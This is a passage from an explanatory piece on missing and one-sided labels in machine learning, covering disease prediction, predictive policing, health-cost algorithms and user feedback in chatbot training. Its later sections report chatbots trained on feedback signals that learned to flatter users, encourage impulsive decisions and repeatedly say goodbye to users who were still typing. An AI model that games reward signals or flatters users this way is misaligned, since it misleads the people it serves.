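Their simulations gave each patient ten features and counted patients as ill if a score based on those features reached 5. Doctors tested everyone in one group who reached 5, but in the other group the testing threshold rose in steps from 5 to 7, with a small chance of a test for anyone below it. When the higher-risk group had the higher threshold, both performance gaps grew. When the lower-risk group had it, the difference in AUC never exceeded 0.01 and the cross-group gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, even as the share of that group's cases that doctors missed approached 100%. Most of the ill patients were in the higher-risk group, so the predictor could learn from them which features indicated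 illness. In the simulations where patients with the same features had different risks depending on their group, the gaps widened as one group's rule for illness diverged from the rule doctors used for testing.

An AUC gap near zero can hide poor calibration, because AUC measures only how patients are ranked. The simulations may also understate the problem. In the setting where patients with the same features have the same risk, healthy patients never have s = 1, while ill patients always have some chance of it. With unlimited data, a flexible predictor would therefore rank every ill patient above every healthy one, regardless of the threshold for testing. The gaps in that simulation must come from having too few recorded cases. Real patients have intermediate risks, such as 0.4 and 0.7, so a predictor can misrank patients from different groups even with unlimited data.

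Chang and colleagues also looked for testing gaps in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital. They compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to have blood counts, metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays, arterial blood gas tests and a test for heart failure. The two groups may have come to hospital with different illnesses, so this gap doesn't establish that Black patients were undertested. It is still a good reason not to treat a missing test in these records as a negative result.

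If doctors then use the predictor to decide whom to test, the error can grow each time a model is retrained. Patients with low scores get fewer tests, so fewer of their cases reach the next training set, and a model trained on it will give similar patients even lower scores.

### Fairness constraints on incomplete labels

Builders often try to prevent unequal treatment by adding a constraint to training. Equal opportunity requires the predictor to find the same share of actual positives in each group. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate in each group, which is the share of actual negatives that the predictor wrongly flags. In practice, builders have to compute both constraints from s.

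Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, show that such constraints can do harm. In an income dataset, they flipped 30% of women's labels, left men's labels unchanged, and then required equal true positive rates on the altered labels. Accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%, so the predictor could barely tell the two income classes apart.

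Those flips went in both directions, however. When the only errors are missed cases, the result depends on the constraint. If cases go missing at random within each group, each group's recorded cases are a random sample of its true cases, so the true positive rate computed from s is correct. Sharma and Deshpande prove that equal opportunity on the recorded labels is then the same as equal opportunity on the true labels.

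The equal opportunity constraint can even correct for the missing records. Suppose the best possible rule misclassifies 20% of people in each group, and c is 1 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Of the people in B whom this rule would flag, 80% are ill but only 32% have a case on record, so an unconstrained learner does better on the recorded data by flagging nobody in B. Under the constraint, it would have to flag nobody in A either, which would add many errors on A's correct labels. Blum and Stangl prove that the constrained learner recovers the best rule as long as group A is large enough. With these numbers, B can make up as much as 62% of the data. Beyond that, the constrained learner flags nobody in either group.

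The proof assumes that the best rule flags the same share of each group and makes errors at the same rate in both, which implies that illness is equally common in the two groups. It also assumes that the missing cases are a random selection. If doctors record only cases with typical symptoms, a predictor that recognises those symptoms will appear to find every case, no matter how many unrecorded cases it misses.

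Equalized odds is riskier. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 200 of them ill, and a predictor finds 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both groups. This predictor satisfies equalized odds, but with c at 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, it appears to violate equalized odds when measured against the recorded labels.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded negatives | 840 | 920 |
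| Of these, ill | 40 | 120 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Missed cases flagged | 32 | 96 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 13% | 19% |

The predictor seems to raise more false alarms in B because it correctly flags people whose illness was never recorded. To equalize the apparent rates, a builder could make it flag fewer people in B, but it would then miss more of B's cases. The builder could instead keep the flags in B unchanged and make the predictor flag about 49 more healthy people in A, which would help nobody.

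Wang and colleagues also give a formula for how much a predictor violates equalized odds on the true labels when it satisfies equalized odds on the recorded ones. The formula doesn't hold in this example because it assumes that the predictor flags missed cases no more often than other recorded negatives. Missed cases have the features of ill people, so any useful predictor will flag them more often. Wang and colleagues' warning about equalized odds still applies, and the example gives another reason for it.

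### When the inputs are incomplete

Features can also be under-reported. In *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) studied features where a zero may mean either "none" or "not recorded". American government agencies, for example, often hold medical claims for people with public insurance but not for people with private insurance. A privately insured parent who has had years of mental-health treatment may look the same in the data as one who has had none.

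Suppose half the people in each of two equally large groups had a treatment, and the true risk is 0.5 for them and 0.1 for everyone else. The labels are complete, but the data include only 80% of the treatments in group A and 40% in group B. A predictor without access to group membership learns a risk of 0.5 for people with a recorded treatment and about 0.21 for people without one, because some of those people were treated. The apparent effect of treatment shrinks from 0.4 to 0.29. At a cut-off of 0.3, the predictor selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B, although the two groups have the same risks.

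Including group as an input would help here, because the predictor could then learn that a zero corresponds to a risk of 0.25 in B and 0.17 in A. But when labels are incomplete, the same input lets the predictor learn the recording gap between the groups.

When there are several inputs, the model puts less weight on the incomplete one and changes the weights of those correlated with it. Akpinar and colleagues show that the group with more missing data is usually selected too rarely. The opposite can happen if the missing input is a medicine that lowers risk and that mostly sick people take, because patients whose medicine isn't recorded will appear to be at higher risk than they are. In the paper's experiments with income and criminal-justice data, the group with missing data was generally selected less often, and the effect grew as more data went missing.

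They also used records of newborns from a US county to predict which children Child Protective Services would remove from their families within three years. When they set the behavioural-health inputs to zero for all families without Medicaid, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often. The full effect may be larger, because the original records were probably already missing much of this information for privately insured families. Here the better-off families have less complete records, which helps them if selection leads to an investigation but hurts them if it leads to an offer of help.

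Deleting the behavioural-health inputs reversed the disparity between Medicaid families and others, and increased the selection of Black families when the county selected fewer than about 7% of all families. Recovering the correct weights wasn't a reliable solution either. In the criminal-justice data, a model with the correct weights produced larger disparities than one trained on the incomplete inputs, because it still predicted from incomplete records but no longer used other inputs to compensate for the missing information.

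## Crime reports and health spending as training labels

Police departments in several countries have used software that predicts where crime will happen, so that officers can patrol those places first. Critics objected that such software learns from arrests, which depend on where officers already go. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, answered that it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said they relied on victims' reports. But victims call the police much more often in some places than in others, so these reports can mislead a predictor too.

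### A simulated Bogotá

To measure how much this matters, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, needed estimates of both crime and reporting for each district of a city. Few surveys provide these, but one run by Bogotá's chamber of commerce does. It asks about 10,000 randomly chosen residents of the city's 19 urban districts whether they have been victims of a crime that year and, if so, whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of those victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

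The survey doesn't give the locations of unreported crimes, so Akpinar and colleagues simulated both reported and unreported crimes. They generated six years of crimes, with one simulated resident for every 40 real ones, and matched each district's total to its survey rate. They then deleted the unreported share at random within each district to get a second dataset of reported crimes only.

On each dataset they trained a model of the kind PredPol had published, which comes from earthquake forecasting. Each crime raises the expected rate nearby for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. For a single cell on the map, the simplest version is

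expected rate today = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω × days since crime i)

where μ is the background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. An unreported crime is missing from the sum and from the data used to estimate μ. On average, then, the model should learn roughly the true rate times c, as in the earlier derivation.

The cells were squares one kilometre wide. Akpinar and colleagues discarded the first 500 days and trained on the next 1,500. On each of 189 later days, they marked the 50 cells with the highest predictions, about 5.7% of the city's area, as hot spots. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times with newly simulated crimes.

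The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model trained on reported crimes predicted 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% did. The survey rates explain the direction of the error. A larger share of residents were victims in Usaquén (18%) than in Kennedy (13%), but a smaller share were victims who had told the police (2.3%, compared with 3.6% in Kennedy).

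Usaquén's reporting rate was a little over half the average across districts, yet it lost four-fifths of its hot spots. Only cells ranked above a cutoff get patrols, so a cell that slips from 45th place to 55th gets none.

For each district, Akpinar and colleagues also recorded the lowest true crime rate among the cells the model selected. Because of the scaling, only the ratios between these rates are meaningful.

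| District | Victims who reported | Lowest true rate selected (crimes per cell per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 0.27 |

To be selected, a cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy. If only reporting rates mattered, the ratio would be 28/15, or about 1.9, and Usaquén would be at the top of the table. Some of the difference probably comes from the measure, which is a minimum. The model selected nearly half of Kennedy's cells on a typical day, so there were many chances for a single low-crime cell to be selected and lower Kennedy's minimum.

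A much simpler model, a moving average of each cell's past crimes, produced similar errors, so the earthquake formula didn't cause them. The simulation also favored the main model, which had nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes.

The study is less reliable as a description of the real Bogotá. If the survey divided its sample evenly among districts, each district's reporting rate is based on about 65 victims and has a typical sampling error of about five percentage points. Much of the spread between 13% and 33% could therefore be noise. The survey also records where victims live, which may not be where the crimes happened.

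### Dividing by the reporting rate

A police department that knew each district's reporting rate could divide every prediction by it before choosing the top 50 cells. Akpinar and colleagues tried this with the exact rates from their simulation. The number of hot spots in most districts came close to the true number, but the model still chose the wrong cells. In Usaquén, the corrected model chose cells with visibly less crime than the model trained on all crimes did.

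Dividing every cell's report count by the same district-wide reporting rate can't change the cells' order within the district. Suppose two cells in a district with 13% reporting have 100 and 80 crimes. They should produce about 13 and 10 reports, but each count typically varies by about three, so the quieter cell will have more reports about a quarter of the time. In those cases, dividing by 0.13 still ranks the quieter cell higher. It also turns each extra report into nearly eight estimated crimes, so a cell with a few more reports than usual can overtake busier cells in districts where people report more.

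In the simulation, every crime in a district was equally likely to reach the police, so these errors came from chance alone. In a real city, neighbourhoods within a district would also differ in c, and district rates can't correct for that. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would need a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

### When patrols produce the data

Patrols did not affect the data in the Bogotá simulation, but they do in the model from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). The model has one officer, two areas, and an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

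Ensign and colleagues prove that if the two areas have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols is random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. They also prove that if the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. The officer in this model never overlooks or invents a crime, so the record goes wrong only because it leaves out the area the officer didn't visit.

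Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive from both areas every day. If residents report at the true rates, 10% and 11%, the correct share of patrols for the second area is 11/21, or 52.4%. According to Ensign and colleagues' formula, a model that weights reports and crimes found on patrol equally settles at 53.6%, and a model that uses only reports settles at the correct 52.4%.

Victims' reports avoid the feedback loop if the model uses nothing else and patrols don't change how often people report. They lead to the right answer only if victims in both areas also report the same share of crimes. If two areas have equal crime but victims report 28% of it in the first and 13% in the second, a model trained on reports alone would send 68% of patrols to the first area. That error would stay the same over time.

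The two problems need different remedies. Ensign and colleagues fix the feedback loop by discarding some of the crimes that officers find, and more of them in the areas officers visit most. This corrects for uneven patrols but not for crimes that nobody reported. They warn that their solutions might not work if reports don't reflect true crime.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of data, using real crime records from Baltimore. The researchers simulated 300 days of policing with 40 or 400 officers. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and the detected crimes were fed back to the model. In half of the eight settings, the model also received residents' reports. The study compared PredPol's method with two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping,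 which estimates the density of past crimes.

PredPol's method detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings and divided police most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But its patrols became more unequal across individual neighbourhoods over time in all eight. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, and mostly towards White ones when the data covered all crimes, although Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations.

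These results are weak evidence about the effect of reporting gaps, because Semsar and colleagues gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported in every neighbourhood. A uniform reporting rate cancels out of the ranking. They also treated the police records as a complete list of crimes, so the simulation's "true" crimes excluded any that Baltimore's residents had never reported. They acknowledge both limitations. The shift towards White neighbourhoods is evidence that feedback can favour different groups in different cities, but not that missing reports have little effect.

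### Who reports less?

Bogotá's lowest reporting rate was in Usaquén, one of its wealthiest districts. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, was also below average at 17%. The districts with too many predicted hot spots ranged from middle class to working and lower class. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's rate was low partly because it had more burglary and theft than other districts, and people are less likely to report crimes they consider minor.

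The mix of crimes could produce gaps like this in the United States too. According to 2018 figures cited by Akpinar and colleagues, police learned of 63% of robberies but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Two neighbourhoods whose residents are equally willing to call the police could therefore have quite different values of c. Akpinar and colleagues also cite an American study that linked neighbourhood disadvantage to lower reporting of simple assaults, but not of robberies or aggravated assaults.

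Reporting doesn't follow a simple pattern by race either. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) uses a national victim survey and police records, which together suggest that police learn of about half of violent offences. Victims and witnesses reported offences by Black offenders at slightly higher rates than offences by White offenders. Reporting can also change suddenly. According to another study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, Milwaukee residents called the police much less often, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, after the local press covered police violence against an unarmed Black man.

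For offences that police discover themselves, the chance of arrest appears to differ by race. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated from a national survey that Black men were more likely than White men to be arrested for the same drug offence or for drunk driving. They then examined four scores that courts and probation services use to predict reoffending, all of which depend heavily on past arrests. Among people in Harris County, Texas, with similar arrest records, Black people scored higher than White people by 0.5 to 2.8% of the scale. Among people with similar estimated offending, the gap was 4.5 to 11%.

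Here the group with the more complete record is harmed, because the same conduct leads to more recorded arrests. Comparing people with equal arrests hides most of the gap. The gap's exact size is uncertain because nobody observed the offences that led to no arrest. Zilka and colleagues estimated how many such offences there were from national surveys and assigned them to individuals partly at random. The gap between Black and White people persisted when they varied their assumptions, but they found no similar increase for Hispanic people, for whom the data were poor.

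To correct crime data, a builder therefore needs evidence about the particular city and type of crime, not a general rule such as "poor areas report less".

### Predictors that allow for missing reports

Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, tried to learn the reporting rates while training a neural network with two branches. One branch estimates true crime in a census tract from past recorded crimes and mobile-phone data on people's movements. The other estimates the reporting rate from features such as poverty and unemployment. In training, the network multiplies the two estimates and compares the product with recorded crime. To make predictions, it uses only the true-crime branch.

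They tested it on 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, using four measures of fairness and comparing three minority groups with White residents. Relative to a similar network that ignored under-reporting, it reduced measured unfairness by more than 5% in 69% of these comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime. Accuracy, measured by F1, fell in seven of the eight combinations of city and crime type. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the hot spots with fewer false alarms. The largest drop was from 0.54 to 0.44, for property crime in Minneapolis.

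Wu and Frias-Martinez could measure accuracy only against recorded crime. Correct predictions of unreported crimes would count as errors, so the lower F1 could reflect worse predictions or better ones.

The fairness gains are also hard to interpret. The network put a smaller share of minority residents in predicted hot spots. If an unusually small share of the crime in their neighbourhoods was reported, a correction should have raised that share of residents. The network may have treated high recorded crime in poor tracts as a sign of good reporting. The tuberculosis models had the same problem with poverty, because recorded counts alone can't separate risk from reporting.

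Forecasts of COVID-19 have a similar problem. In *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods*, Smolyak, Abrar and colleagues (2024) compared simple forecasting models for US counties trained on official case counts with models trained on counts corrected by two published methods. They measured fairness by dividing the average forecast error in counties where a minority group predominated by the average error in mostly White counties, so a ratio of 1 means equal errors.

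The first method estimates the trend in infections from both cases and deaths. In 1,933 counties, it generally kept the ratio as close to 1 as before or moved it closer. But the ratio for mostly Black counties had started below 1, so moving it closer to 1 reduced an advantage for these counties. The second method divides deaths by a fatality rate from South Korea, where testing was widespread, after adjusting for age. Its effects were mixed in the first period, from April to May 2020. In the second, from late April to mid-June, it increased the errors in mostly Black counties relative to those in mostly White ones.

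One possible reason is that the second method assumes that death counts are complete and that fatality depends only on age, and both assumptions can fail differently for different groups. The first method's better result doesn't show that its forecasts were closer to the truth, because Smolyak and colleagues scored each model against its own kind of data, corrected or official. They did this because nobody knew how many people were infected each day.

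### Health spending in place of illness

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues cite industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), they examined a widely used example that predicts how much a patient's care will cost. Unusually, their dataset included the tool's scores, its inputs and the patients' later health.

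Researchers compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with the patients' actual health, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The hospital's programme automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk, and doctors decided whether to select those from the 55th to the 96th. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that Black patients at the 97th percentile had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

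Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how this affected selection by simulating a fairer choice. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The tool predicted cost well enough, but Black patients had worse access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Even when spending was equal, need could differ because, as Scientific American explains, more of the spending on Black patients went on things like emergency visits for complications of diabetes or high blood pressure.

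Obermeyer and colleagues then tested versions that predicted other quantities, and offered free help to organisations that wanted to remove bias from their own tools, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that a later corrected version was much fairer and more accurate, and that the original findings came from one tool at one academic medical centre. The figures of 26% and 46.5% may therefore not apply elsewhere, but any tool that predicts cost could make the same kind of error where access to care is unequal.

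### A missing label and a wrong target

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $1,500 on Black patients. A White patient with four conditions costs $8,000 and a Black patient with five costs $7,500, so a perfect predictor of cost ranks the healthier patient first. The arithmetic is similar to that of unequal reporting, with dollars per condition in place of c. But here the spending figures are correct, so an auditor looking for missing bills would find none.

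Finding the unreported crimes in Bogotá and adding them to the data would have repaired the labels. Complete bills would not have fixed the hospital's labels, so the builders had to predict something other than spending. A builder who treats both problems as "biased data" could spend a lot of money checking records that contain no errors.

The right label depends on what the predictor is for. An insurer that wants to forecast its budget should predict spending. A police dispatcher who needs enough staff to answer calls should predict calls, and unreported crimes don't matter for that purpose. These labels become misleading when a hospital uses spending to find sick people or a police department uses calls to find crime.

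Changing the target can also bring back the problem of missing labels. If the builders of the hospital's tool switch from spending to the number of chronic conditions, they will probably get that number from medical records, which include a condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Patients with poor access to care will have more undiagnosed conditions, so the 26% gap in recorded illness probably understates the true gap, and a predictor trained on diagnoses would still rank some of these patients too low. Predicting diagnoses would probably be much better than predicting cost, but the builders would have to look for missing diagnoses.

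## User reports, ratings and health records in the training of large AI models

Some of the labels used to train large AI models exist only because someone chose to act, by reporting a post, rating a chatbot's answer, or going to a doctor and getting a diagnosis. Most of the time nobody does, and the builder has to decide how to treat the missing label. The earlier result, that the learned risk is the true risk times c, applies only if the builder treats a missing label as a negative.

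Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers to each of two groups, and 700 of the answers in each group satisfy the user. People in group A rate 10% of answers and people in group B rate 2%, whether or not they are satisfied. The builder could count unrated answers as failures, drop them, or have another model predict from the user's next message whether each one was satisfactory. Suppose this model correctly identifies 90% of the satisfied users in A but only 60% of those in B, because it handles B's language less well, and never labels a dissatisfied user as satisfied.

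| Treatment of unrated answers | Apparent satisfaction in A | Apparent satisfaction in B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 7% | 1.4% |
| Dropped | 70% | 70% |
| Filled in by a model | 64% | 43% |

Counting unrated answers as failures produces one-sided label error. Dropping them gives the right percentages here, but leaves 100 ratings from A and only 20 from B, so a model trained on both groups would mostly learn what A likes. Dropping them also fails if satisfaction affects who rates. If satisfied users in B rate 1% of answers and dissatisfied ones rate 4%, the builder gets 7 thumbs up and 12 thumbs down from B, and apparent satisfaction falls to 37%. Filling in the missing ratings with a second model passes on that model's errors.

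### Reverted edits and flagged posts

Wikidata, a public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, search engines and voice assistants, gets about ten edits a second. Volunteers undo the ones they recognise as vandalism. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) used these reverts to train a vandalism detector built on a multilingual language model. They labelled reverted edits as positives and unreverted edits as negatives. They excluded some reverts that are weak evidence of vandalism, such as editors undoing their own work.

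Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that some of the negatives in their test set may be undetected vandalism, so they asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits chosen to cover the full range of model scores. The editor gave a clear verdict on 755. On these edits, the new detector had an AUC of 0.932, while the upper end of the interval for the existing system, ORES, was 0.892. Missed vandalism therefore probably doesn't explain the new detector's advantage.

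The comparison of groups is harder to interpret because it treats reverts as a true record of vandalism. The new detector flagged edits by anonymous users 4.43 times as often as edits by registered users, compared with 5.69 times for ORES. Anonymous users probably do vandalise more. But if volunteers also check anonymous edits more closely, they catch a larger share of the vandalism, and the detector will learn that difference as extra risk. Nobody can tell from the reverts how much of the 4.43 ratio comes from more vandalism and how much from closer checking.

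Social media companies publish less about their labels. According to PPC Land, the model that ranks posts on X predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in 15 possible ways, including reporting it. To learn to predict reports, the model needs examples of posts that users saw and didn't report, presumably labeled 0. Like records of calls to the police, these labels are fine for predicting reports but misleading for judging which posts are harmless.

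Reporting is harder in some languages than in others. According to KTVZ, an internal Facebook note from January 2021 found that only a few of the categories for reporting hate speech in Afghanistan had been translated into Pashto. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports that Facebook's pages explaining its hate-speech rules weren't available in Pashto or Dari, the country's two main languages. Missing reports may also matter more in such languages, because a moderation system that can't process a language relies more on signals such as user reports, according to Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026).

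This is good evidence of a barrier, but it doesn't measure how many harmful posts went unreported. TechCentral reported that Facebook had a hate-speech classifier for Urdu but none for Pashto. That is a simpler problem than biased training, since there was no Pashto classifier to learn the reporting gap.

For some groups, even the direction of the reporting gap is uncertain. Social media users interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) worried that people from marginalised groups carry a greater burden of reporting. If these people report most of the abuse aimed at them, that abuse may be recorded more completely than other abuse. No published study appears to have measured how reporting rates differ by language, or tested how such a difference affects a trained moderation model.

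Some flags are also false positives, which the simple formula leaves out. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites research on people who flag posts to express political disagreement or pursue a vendetta. MPR News reports complaints from Syrian journalists and activists that supporters of Bashar Assad flagged dissidents' posts in large numbers. Suppose 5% of posts in each of two communities break the rules and users report half of these, but an organised group also flags 5% of the harmless posts in the second community. Flags would then cover 2.5% of posts in the first community and 7.25% in the second, and a model trained on them would learn to treat posts from the second as nearly three times as likely to break the rules.

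Human review can remove most false flags. On Yahoo Answers, inspectors checked each abuse report, and *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that reported content was very likely to have broken the rules. But reviewers can reject valid reports. Human Rights Myanmar identified Facebook posts that it judged to be hate speech and reported the ones that Facebook hadn't already deleted. Facebook removed only a small share of the reported posts, and over a third of all the posts identified were still online after a month. A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions would count such posts as harmless despite the reports. For these labels, c is the chance that a user reports a harmful post multiplied by the chance that a reviewer agrees. The Myanmar study doesn't compare languages, so it can't show whether reviewers are unusually unlikely to agree with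 reports there.

If the platform trains only on posts that reviewers have seen, it drops the unreported ones instead of counting them as harmless. Its labels are then selective, and its classifier may do badly on the kinds of post that people rarely report.

### Hearts from chatbot users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, is an unusually clear example of chatbot training that counts silence as a negative. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would add a heart to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Answers with a heart were labelled 1 and all others 0, whether or not the user had liked them. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, but Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million examples. This makes the model's scores higher than the real rate of hearts but shouldn't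 change how it ranks answers.

A model trained to predict hearts learns the chance that a user likes an answer multiplied by the chance that a user who likes it adds a heart. The share of satisfied users who add a heart seems to vary a lot between kinds of answer. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to close a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, and filtering the training data hardly helped.

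Han and colleagues then used these scores as a reward to train the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave the hearts reward a moderate weight in one version and a high weight in another, and tested both on real users against a version without that reward.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
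| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the high-weight version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The chatbot evidently learned what makes people click as well as what they like. This is strong evidence that differences in who or what gets a reaction can change a large model's behaviour, but here the difference was between kinds of answer. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, not by group of users.

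They also found a correlation of 0.95, across ten versions of the chatbot, between the predicted and actual change in hearts. That doesn't test whether hearts measure satisfaction, since it only compares changes in hearts with predictions of those changes. New users who gave hearts more often were also more likely to be active a week or two later, which is somewhat better evidence, though people who already liked the product may have done more of both.

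A difference in how often groups give hearts wouldn't necessarily matter. Meta's training method generates four answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If the person asking belongs to a group that gives hearts half as often, all four scores fall by half and the same answer is kept. The difference becomes a problem when groups like different answers and the model can't tell which group the person asking belongs to.

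Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, use a chatbot. People in A give 4 hearts for every 1,000 answers they like, and people in B give 1.

| | Cheerful answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Liked by A | 70% | 50% |
| Liked by B | 40% | 70% |
| Liked by all users | 55% | 60% |
| Hearts per 1,000 answers | 1.6 | 1.35 |

The chatbot will learn to be cheerful with everyone, although more people prefer the plain answer. Excluding users who don't rate answers wouldn't solve this. If A's members are four times as likely to click thumbs up or thumbs down, they supply 80% of the ratings, and the cheerful answer still scores higher, 64% to 54%.

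### Thumbs, and who clicks them

User ratings probably helped make GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic in April 2025. After an update, it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, so OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave that more weight than the doubts of some expert testers.

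The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI gives no figures on who rated answers and doesn't explain what it did with unrated ones. A thumbs down already provides a negative label, so OpenAI had less need to treat a missing rating as negative. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. People may rate flattery highly at the time and regret acting on it later, which would be a problem even if every user rated every answer.

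*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on this from over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that users gave these a thumbs up more often than average. The rate was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice or value judgements in ways they often came to regret.

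The study warns that users who rate conversations are not typical, and that its ratings may over-represent problematic conversations. Signs of vulnerability among the raters became more common during 2025, but this could be because the mix of people giving ratings changed. For example, as chatbots make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may give a thumbs-down to complain about them.

Developers don't have to train models directly on these ratings. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference to the chatbot. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not change the rate of harmful answers much. This preference model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the result is weak evidence of how a model trained directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings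 would behave.

Preference models often learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Meta's helpfulness reward used choices by expert annotators. In the usual model, each answer gets a score r, and

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If nobody chooses between a pair, it adds nothing to the training data, so a missing choice can't be mislabelled. The results still depend on who makes the choices. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, in which preferences between chatbots varied by group and the averages hid the preferences of minorities. This supports half of the cheerful-and-plain example, that groups like different answers.

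There is much less evidence that some groups click feedback buttons more than others. Frik and colleagues describe user research on AI feedback tools as scarce. They examined the tools in 32 products, and some were hard to find or unclearly worded, which could easily deter some people more than others. But they included only products available in English, and they studied design, not who responds. Large differences by language, age or education are plausible, but solid public measurements of them seem to be lacking.

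Some developers now use a model to fill in missing ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied a chat tool for programmers in which users had rated 0.6% of turns, and ratings appeared in 2% of conversations. A model that judged sentiment from the programmers' next messages could cover about 67% of conversations. It couldn't cover users who asked one question and left, because they sent no next message.

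*Learning through Discernment* (2026) scores users' reactions from 0 for a wrong answer to 100 for a right one, and treats silence, sarcasm and hedging as unclear. This avoids counting a silent user as dissatisfied. The method could still under-represent people who complain indirectly, if the model mistakes their politeness for hedging. The paper's experiments are a poor test of this possibility because another language model played the users in two of them.

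### Diagnoses that never happened

Health records are the closest parallel to County B's table. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Delphi-2M, on the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project. Delphi-2M uses a person's medical history to predict their next diagnosis and when it will occur, much as a language model uses text to predict the next word. The labels came from GPs, hospitals, cancer and death registries, and the participants' own reports.

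Delphi-2M learns from the gaps between diagnoses as well as from the diagnoses. If the next event comes after T days and the model predicted a total rate of λ events per day, the penalty for the timing is

λT − log λ

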